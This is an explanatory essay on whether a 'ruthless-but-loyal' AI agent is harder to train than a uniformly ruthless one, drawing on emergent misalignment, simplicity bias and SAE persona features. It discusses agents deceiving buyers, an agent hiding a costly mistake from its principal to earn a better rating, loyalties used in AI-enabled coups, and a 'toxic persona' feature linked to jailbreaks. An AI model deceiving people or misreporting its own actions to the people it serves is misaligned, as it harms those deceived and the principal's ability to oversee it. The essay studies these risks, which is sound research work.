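# Is an AI that is ruthless to outsiders but loyal to its principal harder to train than one that is ruthless to everyone?

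## The two policies and what "harder to learn" means

An AI agent is a program that acts on someone's behalf, such as by answering messages, making offers, or buying and selling. Today, it is usually a large language model with access to tools. The person or organization it serves is its principal, a term from the law of agency. An outsider is anyone else its actions affect.

Some principals want an agent that treats outsiders badly. A trader may want one that bluffs and a government may want one that spies, but both want the agent to be loyal to them. It is an open question in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems act as their designers intend, whether training can produce such an agent. One argument holds that an AI trained to be ruthless to other people will tend to become ruthless in general, because a single trait is simpler than a rule about whom to be ruthless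 to. This argument is difficult to judge partly because "harder" can mean three different things.

### A negotiator that reports to its owner

Suppose a dealer in used farm machinery trains an agent to sell her stock by message and to deceive buyers. The agent invents rival bids and keeps quiet about a cracked gearbox. On Tuesday it misreads its instructions and promises a buyer a two-year warranty, which the dealer will have to honor. On Friday she asks the agent for an account of the week. A report that leaves out the warranty would please her more and earn the agent a better rating.

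In machine learning, a policy is the rule, written or not, that determines what an agent does in each situation. Under uniform ruthlessness, the agent harms anyone, including its principal, when doing so is advantageous. Under the ruthless-but-loyal policy, it harms outsiders when doing so is advantageous but serves its principal faithfully. The two agents look the same from Monday to Thursday, but only the loyal one tells the dealer about the warranty.

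Lawyers have a settled account of what faithful service involves. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026), a test for AI agents that bargain on a user's behalf, takes its list of duties from the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an American digest of agency law. The agent must act loyally for the principal's benefit, stay within its actual authority, keep the principal's confidences, and be candid and diligent. The usual scores for negotiating agents (how often they reach agreement, how much they gain) measure none of this, so the dealer's agent could close every sale and still fail her on Friday.

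Loyalty to a principal need not be secret. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* uses "secret loyalty" only for a model that someone has intentionally caused to advance a particular actor's interests without disclosing it. The dealer's agent does not fit that definition, because the buyers know whom it works for.

It is also normal for an AI to treat its principal and outsiders differently. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic's description of how its Claude models should behave, separates principals from "non-principal" parties. In a negotiation, for example, Claude should be honest and considerate toward the other side without representing that side's interests. The ruthless-but-loyal policy differs because it makes honesty itself depend on who is listening, and the dispute is over how hard that is to learn.

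Experiments have already produced the deceiving half of the example without deliberately training for deceit. Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026), in *Used Car Salesbots?*, had language models haggle over groceries and then trained a small one, Qwen3-8B, with its own profit as the reward. Training the seller raised the average price by 0.35 or 0.47 of the amount at stake between the two sides, depending on the training method. With the more aggressive method, the average price exceeded what the goods were worth to the buyer, so the buyer lost money on average. Another model, acting as judge, rated the trained seller's honesty up to 0.72 points lower on a scale from 0 to 4. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, found something similar in simulated marketing, where a 6.3% gain in sales came with a 14.0% rise in deceptive claims, even though the models were instructed to stay truthful.

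The haggling experiment has no principal, though. Nobody asks the trained seller afterwards what it promised, so the result doesn't show what would happen on Friday.

*Loyal Agents* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests loyalty with a principal, an agent and an opponent. It measures whether the agent keeps the principal's exploitable secrets and bases its decisions on evidence the principal has authorized. Capable models often fail at this. In a rental negotiation, GPT-5.5 disclosed its user's budget to the other side. So general ability and ordinary safety training do not reliably produce loyalty, even in an agent nobody has taught to cheat. But the experiments measure loyalty under pressure from an opponent, and the agent never faces the dealer's Friday problem, in which a lie would fool the principal.

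### How training produces a policy

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Gradient descent is the standard way to set them. The training program measures how far the model's outputs on some examples are from the desired ones (the loss), changes each weight slightly to lower the loss, and repeats. Each step is θ ← θ − η∇L(θ), where θ is the weights, L is the loss, ∇L is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and η sets the step size.

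Developers start with pretraining, which teaches the model to predict how text continues in an enormous collection of books, web pages, code and conversations. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) point out in *The Persona Selection Model* that predicting text well requires modeling the people in it, including their goals and personalities.

Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. AI companies do a great deal of it to turn a text predictor into a helpful assistant, a stage they call post-training, and the dealer then does a little more with her negotiations. In Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil*, the computer scientist Maarten Buyl says fine-tuning data is many orders of magnitude smaller than pretraining data. Fine-tuning may use example answers for the model to imitate or, as in reinforcement learning, scores for the model's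 own answers.

Many settings of the weights fit the same examples equally well. Inductive bias is a learner's tendency to end up at some of those settings rather than others because of its architecture, its starting weights and the way gradient descent updates them. A simplicity prior is a tendency toward solutions with a short description, and the argument that ruthlessness will spread to the principal depends heavily on it.

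A persona is a character with consistent traits that a language model can simulate. Marks and colleagues suggest that post-training selects and refines one such character, the Assistant, and that each new example shifts it toward the sort of character who would give that answer. They are unsure how complete this account is. If it is right, an example in which the dealer lies about a gearbox could shift the Assistant toward a crook who would cheat his employer too, or toward a loyal employee who lies only to customers, since both are common in human writing.

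Emergent misalignment is broad harmful behavior that appears after fine-tuning on one narrow kind of misconduct. In the standard case, from *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026), a model trained to write insecure code gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. The essay *Emergent misalignment and the Anthropic dispute* argues that government use of frontier models for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons creates a significant risk of the same effect.

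### What the training data leave open

The loss depends only on what the model does on the training examples. If the dealer's examples are all conversations with buyers, the data are one-sided, meaning they show harm to outsiders but never show the principal. The uniformly ruthless agent and the ruthless-but-loyal agent give the same output on every example, so their losses are equal and nothing in the data moves gradient descent from one toward the other. What happens on Friday then depends on inductive bias and on the model she started with.

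She can also add contrast examples, in which the agent doesn't show the behavior because the condition for it is absent. In this case, they are reports to the dealer in which the agent tells the truth even though lying would have been to its advantage. The uniformly ruthless policy gets these examples wrong, which raises its loss, so training pushes the weights away from it.

| Policy | Toward buyers (outsiders) | Toward the dealer (principal) | Fits one-sided data? | Fits data with contrast examples? |
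|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform ruthlessness | Deceives when it pays | Deceives when it pays | Yes | No |
| Ruthless-but-loyal | Deceives when it pays | Truthful | Yes | Yes |
| Deceptive only while bargaining | Deceives when it pays | Truthful in reports, deceptive if she haggles | Yes | Yes, if she only ever asks for reports |
| Honest to everyone | Truthful | Truthful | No | No |

The "No" in the top row depends on the words "although a lie would have paid". A uniformly ruthless agent would also report good weeks honestly, so the dealer can't teach loyalty with sample reports that describe only good weeks. She needs examples of the agent admitting to the warranty. Some of the examples also need to concern things she could not have found out by herself, because otherwise they would also fit a policy of telling her the truth only when she can check.

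The row about bargaining shows that a model can learn the wrong condition. Reports and negotiations differ in format, vocabulary and length as well as in who reads them. A model that followed a rule based on format, vocabulary or length would seem loyal until the dealer bargained with her own agent over its budget.

Gradient descent can produce conditional policies when the training covers both sides of the condition. Miceli-Barone and colleagues also trained a single set of added weights to play both buyer and seller against itself, and the resulting model pushed prices down as a buyer and up as a seller. This supports the dealer's hopes less than it may seem to, because the prompt told the model which role it had, and both roles were rewarded for beating the other party. The talk *Emergent Misalignment*, hosted by the research organization FAR.AI, describes a closer analogue, in which a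 model was trained to write insecure code only when a particular cue, called a trigger, was present. Much of such a dataset can consist of good behavior, and these examples serve the same purpose as the dealer's honest reports.

### Three meanings of "harder"

"Harder to train" may mean that the dealer won't get a ruthless-but-loyal agent by default. If she trains a model only on examples of lying to buyers, it will lie to her too. This is a claim about which policy a model learns when the training data fit both, and it can be tested by training a model only on dealings with outsiders and then checking how it treats its principal. The dealer's model might still be honest with her, because it has already been through a long post-training that rewarded honest help to users, and nothing in her examples directly pushes against that. Whether that honesty survives the new training is an empirical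 question.

Or the claim may be about how many contrast examples, and of what kind, it takes to teach the conditional policy. If two hundred honest reports are enough, the ruthless-but-loyal policy adds only an afternoon of work for the dealer. If every new kind of situation needs its own batch, the extra work could be substantial. Huang and colleagues give some idea of the scale for one component of loyalty. Using about 8,000 training samples across 42 kinds of scenario, they cut the amount of exploitable information that their larger models gave away in a single reply by 31 to 44 percentage points. The number of examples can also understate the work, because somebody has to think of the right ones, and a dealer who has never imagined her agent hiding a mistake will not write a report in which it confesses one.

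The remaining possibility is that the ruthless-but-loyal policy is easy enough to teach but holds up less well with new people and in new situations. The agent must work out in every conversation whom to be loyal to, which a uniformly ruthless agent never has to do. The dealer's accountant may write in her place, a buyer may claim to be the dealer, or the dealer may sell the firm to last month's customer. In Anthropic's scheme, a party counts as an operator or a user because of its role in the conversation, whatever kind of entity it is, so a fixed list of names would not be enough. The agent may mistakenly be candid with a buyer and lose the dealer a sale, or it may deceive the dealer in a report. Behavior that appears where its condition is not met is called leakage, and the leakage the dealer has to fear is deceit toward her.

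These claims can be true or false independently of one another, and evidence for one is easily mistaken for evidence for another. If a model trained on one-sided data becomes ruthless to everyone, that is evidence about the default, which is what a model learns when nobody teaches it to distinguish its principal from outsiders. It is very little evidence about how much effort it takes to teach that distinction, since nobody in the experiment tried. If a model learns to misbehave only when it sees a trigger word, that shows the training used was enough to teach that condition. It doesn't show what the model would have done without that training, or whether "my principal" is as easy to recognize as a fixed word.

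The answer matters most where betrayal would do the most harm. *AI-enabled coups*, the summary of a 2025 report on how a small group could use AI to seize power, describes a leader who replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to one person. If loyalty is hard to combine with ruthlessness, those systems might turn on the leader too. One commenter on the summary adds that a coup leader cannot easily use people to keep the AIs in check, because most people oppose the plan. If the combination is easy to train, this risk won't deter anyone. If it is hard only by default, the risk would deter only careless leaders, since anyone who knows about the problem can add contrast examples. Poor performance in new situations is a better deterrent, because a coup is a new situation that can't be fully rehearsed. Even then, the essay *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer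 motivations?* suggests that many attackers might tolerate a 90% risk of AI takeover for a 10% chance of a loyal superintelligence.

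## Arguments from learning theory

Uniform ruthlessness can be written as the instruction "deceive when it helps". The ruthless-but-loyal policy is "deceive when it helps, unless the reader is your principal". The exception makes the second instruction longer, so a learner with a simplicity prior will favor the first. Measuring the difference in bits shows how strong this preference is and how little evidence an ideal learner would need to overcome it.

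### The argument in bits

The formal tool is minimum description length, which treats learning as data compression. Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, explain it with a sender and a receiver who both have the inputs of a dataset. The sender transmits a hypothesis about how the outputs depend on the inputs, and then the outputs themselves, encoded with the help of that hypothesis. The total cost in bits is

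L(h) = −log₂ α(h) − log₂ p(Y | X, h)

where α(h) is the prior probability of hypothesis h, X is the inputs, Y is the outputs, and p(Y | X, h) is the probability that h gives to those outputs. The hypothesis with the lowest total is also the one that Bayes' rule makes most probable given the data. A simplicity prior makes α(h) proportional to 2^(−K(h)). Here K(h) is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes h, known as its Kolmogorov complexity.

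Suppose the exception for the dealer takes k bits to write. Before any data arrive, the odds are then 2^k to 1 in favor of uniform ruthlessness. Twenty bits are enough to pick one item from a list of about a million, so 20 is a plausible value of k for an exception that names one person. The odds are then 1,048,576 to 1, though this number is an illustration and was not measured in any model.

Examples of lying to buyers never change these odds, because both policies fit them equally well. An honest report about the warranty shifts the odds by a factor of 99, or log₂(99) ≈ 6.6 bits, if the loyal policy gives that report a probability of 0.99 and the uniformly ruthless policy gives it 0.01.

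| Honest reports in the data | Odds when k = 20 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,048,576 to 1 for uniform ruthlessness |
| 1 | 10,592 to 1 for uniform ruthlessness |
| 2 | 107 to 1 for uniform ruthlessness |
| 3 | 1.08 to 1 for uniform ruthlessness |
| 4 | 92 to 1 for ruthless-but-loyal |

So four examples overturn odds of a million to one. In general, the dealer needs more than k / log₂(p/q) examples, where the loyal and uniform policies assign probabilities p and q, respectively, to the honest report. This number grows in proportion to k, so even a very long exception of 1,000 bits would need only 151 examples.

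The choice of examples matters more than the length of the exception. If a lie would have gained the agent so little that a uniformly ruthless agent would be honest half the time, each honest report provides about one bit of evidence and the dealer needs 21 reports. If that agent would be honest 90% of the time, she needs 146. A report on a good week provides no evidence, because a uniformly ruthless agent would report it honestly too.

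The four honest reports also fit an exception based on format, such as "be truthful in anything laid out as a report". If that exception takes only 8 bits to specify, the prior favors it by 12 bits over the one that names the dealer, and more honest reports will never close the gap because they fit both exceptions. Two examples in which she haggles with her own agent and it tells her the truth would close it. The simplicity prior therefore creates a second problem for the dealer, one she may not notice.

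### Why real training need not match the ideal

Gradient descent minimizes only the last term of the formula above. An ordinary loss doesn't penalize length, so if trained networks have a simplicity prior, it has to come from the architecture, the initial weights or the way the optimizer updates them.

Shaw and colleagues trained transformers, the type of network behind today's large language models, with a penalty for description length added to the loss. The task was parity, which means deciding whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s. With an ordinary loss, a transformer fitted its training data perfectly but got only 56.4% of the answers right when tested on strings of other lengths. With the penalty, the score was 60.4%, and the solution took about 2.8 million bits to describe. The researchers built a solution by hand that took only about 870 bits and scored 100%,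 but gradient descent from a random start did not find it. So even if uniform ruthlessness is the simplest policy that fits the training data, training may not find it.

The number k also depends on the programming language used to measure Kolmogorov complexity. Changing the language provably shifts every length by no more than a fixed constant, which stops mattering for a large enough dataset. But the constant can easily be larger than 20 bits, so in a language with a short word for faithful service, the loyal policy might be the shorter of the two.

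One way to avoid choosing a language is to measure the volume of weight space that a behavior occupies. The probability that randomly drawn weights produce a given behavior measures how simple that behavior is for that architecture, and the negative logarithm of that probability is a description length. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) estimated this probability for a small language model, Pythia 31M, at one in 10 to the power of 360 million, or about 1.2 billion bits. Networks that had only memorized their data took up less volume than networks that generalized, which fits the idea that simpler behaviors take up more. But an estimate on this scale cannot detect a 20-bit difference between two policies. The table above also assumes that real training picks solutions strictly in proportion to prior and fit, which Scherlis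 and Belrose think is likely false. They endorse a weaker version, in which volume decides between broad regions of weight space but not within them.

*Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) extends description length to neural networks through another measure of complexity, the local learning coefficient, which tracks how fast the region of parameters with nearly equal loss shrinks as the tolerance tightens. *Solomonoff induction* (2026), a philosophical critique of universal simplicity priors, argues that no such prior is justified for all data, so it is more useful to ask which assumptions a particular learner makes and where they suit the data. Answering that question for the dealer requires looking at what neural networks do in practice.

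### Do trained networks favor simple functions?

The early evidence came from networks with random weights. Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, argued that far more settings of the weights produce simple functions than complex ones. A follow-up, *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (2019), found that very simple untrained networks favor functions that give nearly the same output for every input, a close formal analogue to treating everyone alike. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020) then found that, to a first approximation, random sampling produces the same functions with the same probabilities as stochastic gradient descent, the usual form of gradient descent, which works on small batches of data.

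*Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest version of this work. They studied functions that map seven bits to one, so there are 128 possible inputs and 2^128 possible functions. They drew 100 million random settings of the network's weights and used compression to estimate each function's complexity, K. A function's probability fell roughly as 2^(−K), which is the prior that the simplicity argument needs.

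They then trained networks on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested them on the other 64. As with the dealer's one-sided dataset, the training data left half the cases open, and about 2 × 10^19 functions fit the training half perfectly. A learner that picked among those functions at random did no better than chance on the other half. The networks did well when the true function was simple, and the function they learned most often was typically simpler than the true one. This is decent evidence for the default claim, because networks of this kind tend to fill in missing cases with something simpler than the truth.

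But the strength of the bias depends on the setup. When Mingard and colleagues gave the same architecture larger starting weights, the bias weakened and the networks generalized much worse. If the prior were 2^(−K/2) instead of 2^(−K), the odds against the dealer's exception would drop from a million to one to about a thousand to one, and two honest reports would be enough.

The number of functions of complexity K grows as 2^K, which almost exactly cancels the prior's preference for simpler functions, so the study's standard networks had roughly equal chances of producing functions at each level of complexity. For every 20-bit exception that names the dealer, there are about a million others, such as "unless the message mentions hail", and together they have about as much prior probability as having no exception. The prior therefore makes it very unlikely that the exception, if there is one,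 is for the dealer, but it doesn't make a policy without exceptions nearly certain.

These networks were small and fully connected. Mingard and colleagues expect that much of the progress in models like GPT-4 comes from biases the optimizer adds to the simplicity bias present at the start of training.

*Trapped by simplicity* (Peters, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether transformers favor simpler functions, measuring simplicity by sensitivity, the average number of input bits that would each change the output if flipped alone. The researchers trained transformers on data with randomly flipped input bits, choosing cases where a much less sensitive function did about as well as the true one. The transformers learned the less sensitive function. Adding a term to the loss that rewarded sensitivity let them find the true function, but only within a narrow range of strengths. This is the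 best direct evidence that transformers, given two rules that fit about equally well, end up with the simpler one. However, the data were random bit strings with a lot of noise, so the result may not carry over to text.

Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, compared transformers with multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which are plain networks without attention. Transformers handled noise better but had trouble learning complicated parity rules, even ones that predicted the answer perfectly. More data did not reliably help. A transformer twice as wide, with 30 times as many examples and twice as many training steps, did worse than the smaller setup. Paren's explanation is that more distinct examples slowed the transformer's progress within its training budget. If the dealer's exception were a hard rule like this, adding varied examples without training for longer could make it harder to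 learn.

*Can Transformers Really Do It All?* (2026) reviews a possible reason for the difficulty. In transformers, highly sensitive functions correspond to sharp solutions, where a small change in the weights raises the loss a lot. Sharp solutions are difficult to find and presumably easy to lose in later training, which would matter for an agent that is retrained regularly.

The strength of the simplicity bias varies with the optimizer, even for transformers. *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026) proves that sharpness-aware minimization, an optimizer that looks for flat regions of the loss, has a weaker simplicity bias than gradient descent. Scherlis and Belrose's account suggests the opposite, because it holds that flat regions are large and that large regions contain simple behaviors. The two works mean different things by "simple".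 Paren points out that the field has no agreed definition, and until it has one, "the simpler policy wins" is too vague to fully count as a prediction.

### Simple patterns first, interactions later

Another line of work concerns the order in which networks learn. *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity* (Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt, 2022) proposed that networks learn the simplest statistics of their data before more complicated ones. In images, for example, they learn the average brightness of each pixel before they learn how pixels vary together. *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (Belrose et al., 2024) tested this by editing images from one class so that their low-order statistics matched those of another class. Early in training, networks treated the edited images as members of the other class.

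Rende, Gerace and colleagues (2024), in *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers*, found the same order in language. They made copies of Wikipedia text that kept only the interactions among small groups of words or word pieces, and tested a transformer on the copies while it trained on the original. For about 20 passes through the data, it did similarly well on all the copies. After about 60 passes, it had stopped improving on the copies limited to smaller groups but kept improving on those that included larger groups.

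In the dealer's fine-tuning data, "the agent lies" is a low-order pattern, while "the agent lies when the reader is a buyer" is an interaction between the reader and the reply. So even with honest reports in the data, a model might learn to lie first and learn the exception later. If the dealer stops training too soon, or if honest reports are so rare that they barely affect the loss, she could get a uniformly ruthless agent from data that are inconsistent with one. But in all these experiments, the networks eventually learned the interactions.

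It is also unclear how much of the tendency to learn simple patterns first comes from the networks themselves. *Position* (2026), a call for more study of how models change during training, raises the possibility that networks learn whatever patterns occur most often, and that simple patterns are common in the world and in the data people collect. If so, the difficulty of training an AI to make an exception for its principal may depend less on how complicated the exception is than on how often it comes up.

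Most of this theory describes networks that start from random weights. The dealer's model has already been through pretraining and post-training, which can change the bias toward simple rules. *In-Context Occam's Razor* (2025) reports a small demonstration with sequences in which each symbol depends on the one, two or three symbols before it. A transformer trained only on sequences with three-symbol dependence kept applying that more complicated rule when its prompt followed a one-symbol pattern. A model with long practice in treating its users and third parties differently might likewise not tend to drop the distinction.

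### Fine-tuning starts from a kind model

This suggests a reply to the simplicity argument. The dealer starts with an assistant that is already honest with everyone, and gradient descent moves in small steps. The smallest change that fits her one-sided data may therefore be for the assistant to lie to buyers and otherwise behave as before.

Whether this works depends on how the model represents the two kinds of reader, as a toy model shows. Let the agent lie when a score s is positive, with

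s = b + u·(reader is a buyer) + c·(reader is the dealer)

Each bracket is 1 if true and 0 if false. The shared weight b starts at −1, and u and c start at 0, so the agent is honest to everyone. We then train it until the score for buyers is +1. Gradient descent changes only the weights active for buyers, b and u, and changes them equally, so they end at b = 0 and u = 1. The agent now lies to buyers, and its score for the dealer has risen from −1 to 0, which leaves it undecided about lying to her.

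Take away u, so that the model has no separate feature for buyers, and b has to do all the work. It rises to +1 and the agent lies to the dealer as readily as to anyone. Take away b instead, start u and c at −1, and training on buyers leaves her score at exactly −1. In a linear model the general rule is

change for the dealer = change for buyers × (x_buyer · x_dealer) / (x_buyer · x_buyer)

where x_buyer and x_dealer are lists of the features active in each case and the dot stands for multiplying them item by item and adding up. In all three versions gradient descent finds the solution closest to the starting weights. The smallest change in the weights just isn't always the smallest change in behavior.

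The description-length argument still applies when training starts from a kind model, because the change "stop being honest" is shorter to state than "stop being honest to buyers". The counterargument that selective ruthlessness is easier to learn because it changes less of the model's behavior assumes a learner that minimizes such changes, and gradient descent does not directly do this on inputs outside the training data.

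*A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (Anguita, Locatello and colleagues, 2026) studies diagonal linear networks, which multiply each input feature by a product of two adjustable weights and are simple enough to solve exactly. It proves that, of all the solutions that fit the fine-tuning data, training picks the one with the lowest total penalty, where each feature has its own penalty. In general, the more pretraining relied on a feature, the lower the penalty for using it again in fine-tuning.

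How far this holds depends on the size of the starting weights in each layer. In some regimes pretraining strongly influences the solution fine-tuning reaches, and in others it has no influence. The same settings also affected generalization in image classifiers and small transformers doing modular arithmetic.

So the starting model matters, which partly supports the reply. If post-training made heavy use of a feature like "this is the person I work for", a policy that depends on it is easy to learn. But a policy based on a feature like "this speaker is a crook" could be just as easy to learn, and then the lying would spread. The theorem also concerns reusing features, not keeping old habits, because the researchers reset the network's output to zero before fine-tuning. It therefore doesn't guarantee that honesty toward the dealer survives. The reply does establish that the overlap between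 buyers and the dealer inside the particular model she starts from, which researchers can measure, matters rather than the length of a rule in the abstract.

### One principal or many

Specifying who is exempt can also complicate a policy in two quite different ways, which the simplicity argument does not distinguish. If the agent only ever serves one dealer, and some internal feature marks her messages, the loyal policy is a linear rule. The rule adds one point if lying is advantageous and one point if the reader is an outsider, and the agent lies when the total is above 1.5. Uniform ruthlessness is the same rule without the second feature and with the threshold lowered to 0.5, so the two policies differ by one weight and a threshold.

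If each feature is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the two policies have the same sensitivity, the measure that Peters and colleagues used. Under uniform ruthlessness, flipping "lying pays" always changes the output and flipping "outsider" never does, so the sensitivity is 1. Under the loyal policy, each flip changes the output half the time, so the sensitivity is ½ + ½ = 1. A bias toward low sensitivity therefore would not lead a transformer to drop the exception for its principal.

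If a company instead sells the agent to many dealers, the same person may be the principal in one conversation and a buyer in the next, so the agent has to compare whoever is writing with whoever it serves. With two people, A and B, it should treat the writer as an outsider only when the writer and the principal are different people. This is the exclusive-or function, XOR, which no linear rule can compute. If A is coded as 0 and B as 1, a linear rule would need a score w₁·writer + w₂·principal + c that is positive only when the two differ. The mismatched cases require w₁ + c > 0 and w₂ + c > 0, which add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2c > 0. The matched cases require c < 0 and w₁ + w₂ + c < 0, which add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2c < 0, contradicting the first sum. The sensitivity of the whole policy also rises, from 1 to 1.5.

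Checking whether two identities match is much easier than solving long parity problems, which are chains of XORs and part of why XOR has a reputation for being hard. *Relational reasoning and generalization using non-symbolic neural networks* (2020) studied whether a plain network with one hidden layer could learn to tell if two items are the same, testing it only on items absent from its training. Tong and Pehlevan (2025), in *Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks*, gave a solution with just four hidden units. Two respond to the sum of the two items and two to the difference. When the items are identical, the difference is zero, so only the sum units, which signal "same", are active. When the items differ and the difference units have large enough output weights, they usually outweigh the sum units and signal "different".

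How many examples a network needs to find this solution depends on how much its internal features change during training. Tong and Pehlevan found that networks whose features changed a lot could handle new items after learning from a few different ones. Networks whose features hardly changed needed far more. In their theory, the number can grow in proportion to the square of the input's dimension. For the company, this suggests that honest reports addressed to a single dealer could be a poor way to teach loyalty to all dealers. The number of different principals in the data may matter more than the number of reports.

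Transformers have an advantage here because attention is already a matching operation. At each position, the model computes a list of numbers called the query and compares it with another list, the key, at every earlier position. It multiplies the two lists item by item and adds the products, giving a large result when the lists match. Checking a message's sender against the name in the instructions is a similar operation. Paren cites a theoretical result that a single attention head can find the relevant inputs of a parity problem where an MLP of comparable size cannot. Peters and colleagues also got transformers to learn the parity of 4 bits hidden among 20, though many training runs failed.

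The comparison also shows that a rule's length in bits is only loosely connected to how hard it is to learn. At 20 bits per name, a list of exemptions for a thousand dealers would take 20,000 bits. The rule "Be honest with whoever the instructions name as your principal" stays the same length however many dealers there are. For a company with many customers, this matching rule is by far the shorter one, even though an exemption for a single named dealer would be easier for a network without attention to learn.

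### Loyalty as a single rule

The loyal policy, described so far as ruthlessness with an exception, can also be stated as one short rule, "Serve the dealer by any means." Both halves of the agent's conduct follow from that rule. The agent lies about the gearbox because that makes the dealer money, and it tells her about the warranty because she needs to know. A person who lied to customers but was honest with the boss would probably not describe the honesty as an exception either. They might say they were doing whatever was best for the boss.

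A uniformly ruthless policy also has to specify who benefits from its deception. Every lie in the dealer's examples benefits her, so a policy of deceiving for the agent's own benefit needs some account of what the agent wants and why that has coincided with her profits so far. Once both policies specify a beneficiary, the difference in length could be close to zero. With k = 0, the odds start even, and a single honest report about the warranty makes them 99 to 1 in favor of loyalty. If the loyal rule were 5 bits shorter, the odds would be 32 to 1 in its favor before any honest reports.

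The length of a policy's description depends on the language used, so counting words can't settle which policy is simpler. The relevant language here is the set of concepts the model has already learned. Pretraining text contains plenty of loyal henchmen and plenty of crooks who cheat everyone, so both policies probably have short descriptions in those concepts. This is the most damaging reply to the simplicity argument as stated, because it challenges the premise that the loyal policy must have the longer description, though it doesn't show that the loyal policy is simpler.

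It also introduces a competing rule, "please the dealer", which is at least as short as "serve the dealer" and fits every lie to a buyer equally well. The two rules differ on Friday, over whether to mention the warranty. If the dealer's ratings reward leaving it out, each one counts against the policy she wants by the same 6.6 bits.

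## Evidence from inside models: is there one switch for harmful character?

Whether loyal ruthlessness is a simple idea for a model depends on which concepts the model already has, and researchers can partly check this by examining its internal activity. Several teams have trained models on one kind of misconduct and then looked for what had changed inside them. If they always found the same generally harmful character, the dealer would have reason to expect her agent to turn on her.

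### Splitting a model's activity into features

A language model represents each token (a word or piece of a word) as a long list of numbers, called activations, which each layer updates in turn. A single number often has no clear meaning, so researchers look for directions, which are fixed patterns across the whole list. A token's activations can contain more or less of a given direction.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that learns a large dictionary of directions. It approximates the activations h of a token as

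h ≈ d₀ + a₁·d₁ + a₂·d₂ + … + a_N·d_N

where d₀ is a constant, each other d is a direction, each a is how strongly that direction is active, and nearly all the a's are zero. Its training rewards accurate reconstruction but allows only a few active directions at a time, which pushes each one to stand for something specific. Researchers call these directions features or latents. They name a feature by reading the passages on which it is most active, so a label like "sarcasm" is an interpretation and may be wrong.

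Those passages show only a correlation. To test whether the feature causes the behavior, researchers steer the model. While it generates text, they change its activations h to h + α·d, where d is the feature's direction and α is positive to add that direction or negative to subtract it. They then check whether the behavior changes.

### The toxic persona in GPT-4o

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) used this method at OpenAI in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. Their SAE had 2.1 million latents, of which 64 could be active on any one token. They trained it on GPT-4o's base model, the version before post-training, because they suspected that the most important concepts form during pretraining.

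They then fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of bad advice on a single subject, such as health, law or car maintenance. Other copies learned from good advice, or from secure or insecure code. The copies trained on bad advice became broadly misaligned. When asked for quick ways to make money, one that had been trained on wrong advice about cars listed robbing a bank first.

The researchers ran the original and the misaligned models on 44 questions and ranked the latents by how much more active they were in the misaligned models. They then steered the original GPT-4o with each of the top 1,000 and kept the ten that caused the most misalignment while leaving at least 90% of answers coherent. The latent that caused the most misalignment ranked tenth by increase in activity, so the researchers called it latent #10.

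In pretraining text, latent #10 is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. In chat logs, it is active on offensive passages and on jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's safety training), and most active on jailbreaks that tell the model to play a character without scruples. Wang and colleagues therefore interpret it as a persona feature, one that represents a whole character, and named it the "toxic persona".

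Turning this feature up made the ordinary GPT-4o answer like a comic-book villain. For example, its response to being offered one wish was a request for unlimited control over everyone's lives. Turning the feature down in the misaligned models made them behave better. According to OpenAI's summary of the work, *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), this removed almost all the misalignment from the model trained on insecure code, but less from the one trained on bad legal information. When steering was strong enough to produce misaligned answers, some of them were incoherent or broke off.

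Another test suggests why training turns the feature on. The researchers turned up latent #10 in the original GPT-4o, without any fine-tuning, and measured the loss on each dataset. The loss fell on every bad-advice dataset and rose on almost every good-advice one. Gradient descent can therefore lower the loss by making the model more villainous, even when the examples contain only wrong answers about brakes. Picking one latent out of 2.1 million adds about 21 bits to the description length, which is small for a change that helps to fit thousands of examples. But any other character with its own latent, including a loyal one, would take the same 21 bits. The dealer could run this test on her own transcripts to see which character's latent lowers the loss most before she trains anything.

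GPT-4o has more than one such switch, though. Several of the other nine latents track sarcasm, and different latents produce different misconduct. Turning up #10 led to more recommendations of illegal acts but no more factual errors, while turning up a latent for satire did produce factual errors. The most interesting result for the dealer is that turning up #10 did not make GPT-4o more likely to bluff by answering confidently when it lacked the tools to find the answer. Turning up a different latent, active on conversations in which one character deceives another, did make it more likely to bluff. If deceit has its own feature, an agent could perhaps learn to deceive without taking on much of the villain's character. Other features work in the opposite direction, as the title of OpenAI's follow-up, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, indicates.

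Wang and colleagues found the misalignment easy to reverse. Training the insecure-code model on about 120 examples of secure code reduced its misalignment to 0.1%, and a similar amount of correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%. But the model corrected with health advice still wrote more insecure code than the one corrected with secure code. The dealer wants this kind of separation, in which the agent keeps one narrow form of misconduct and loses the rest.

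### Villains from the web

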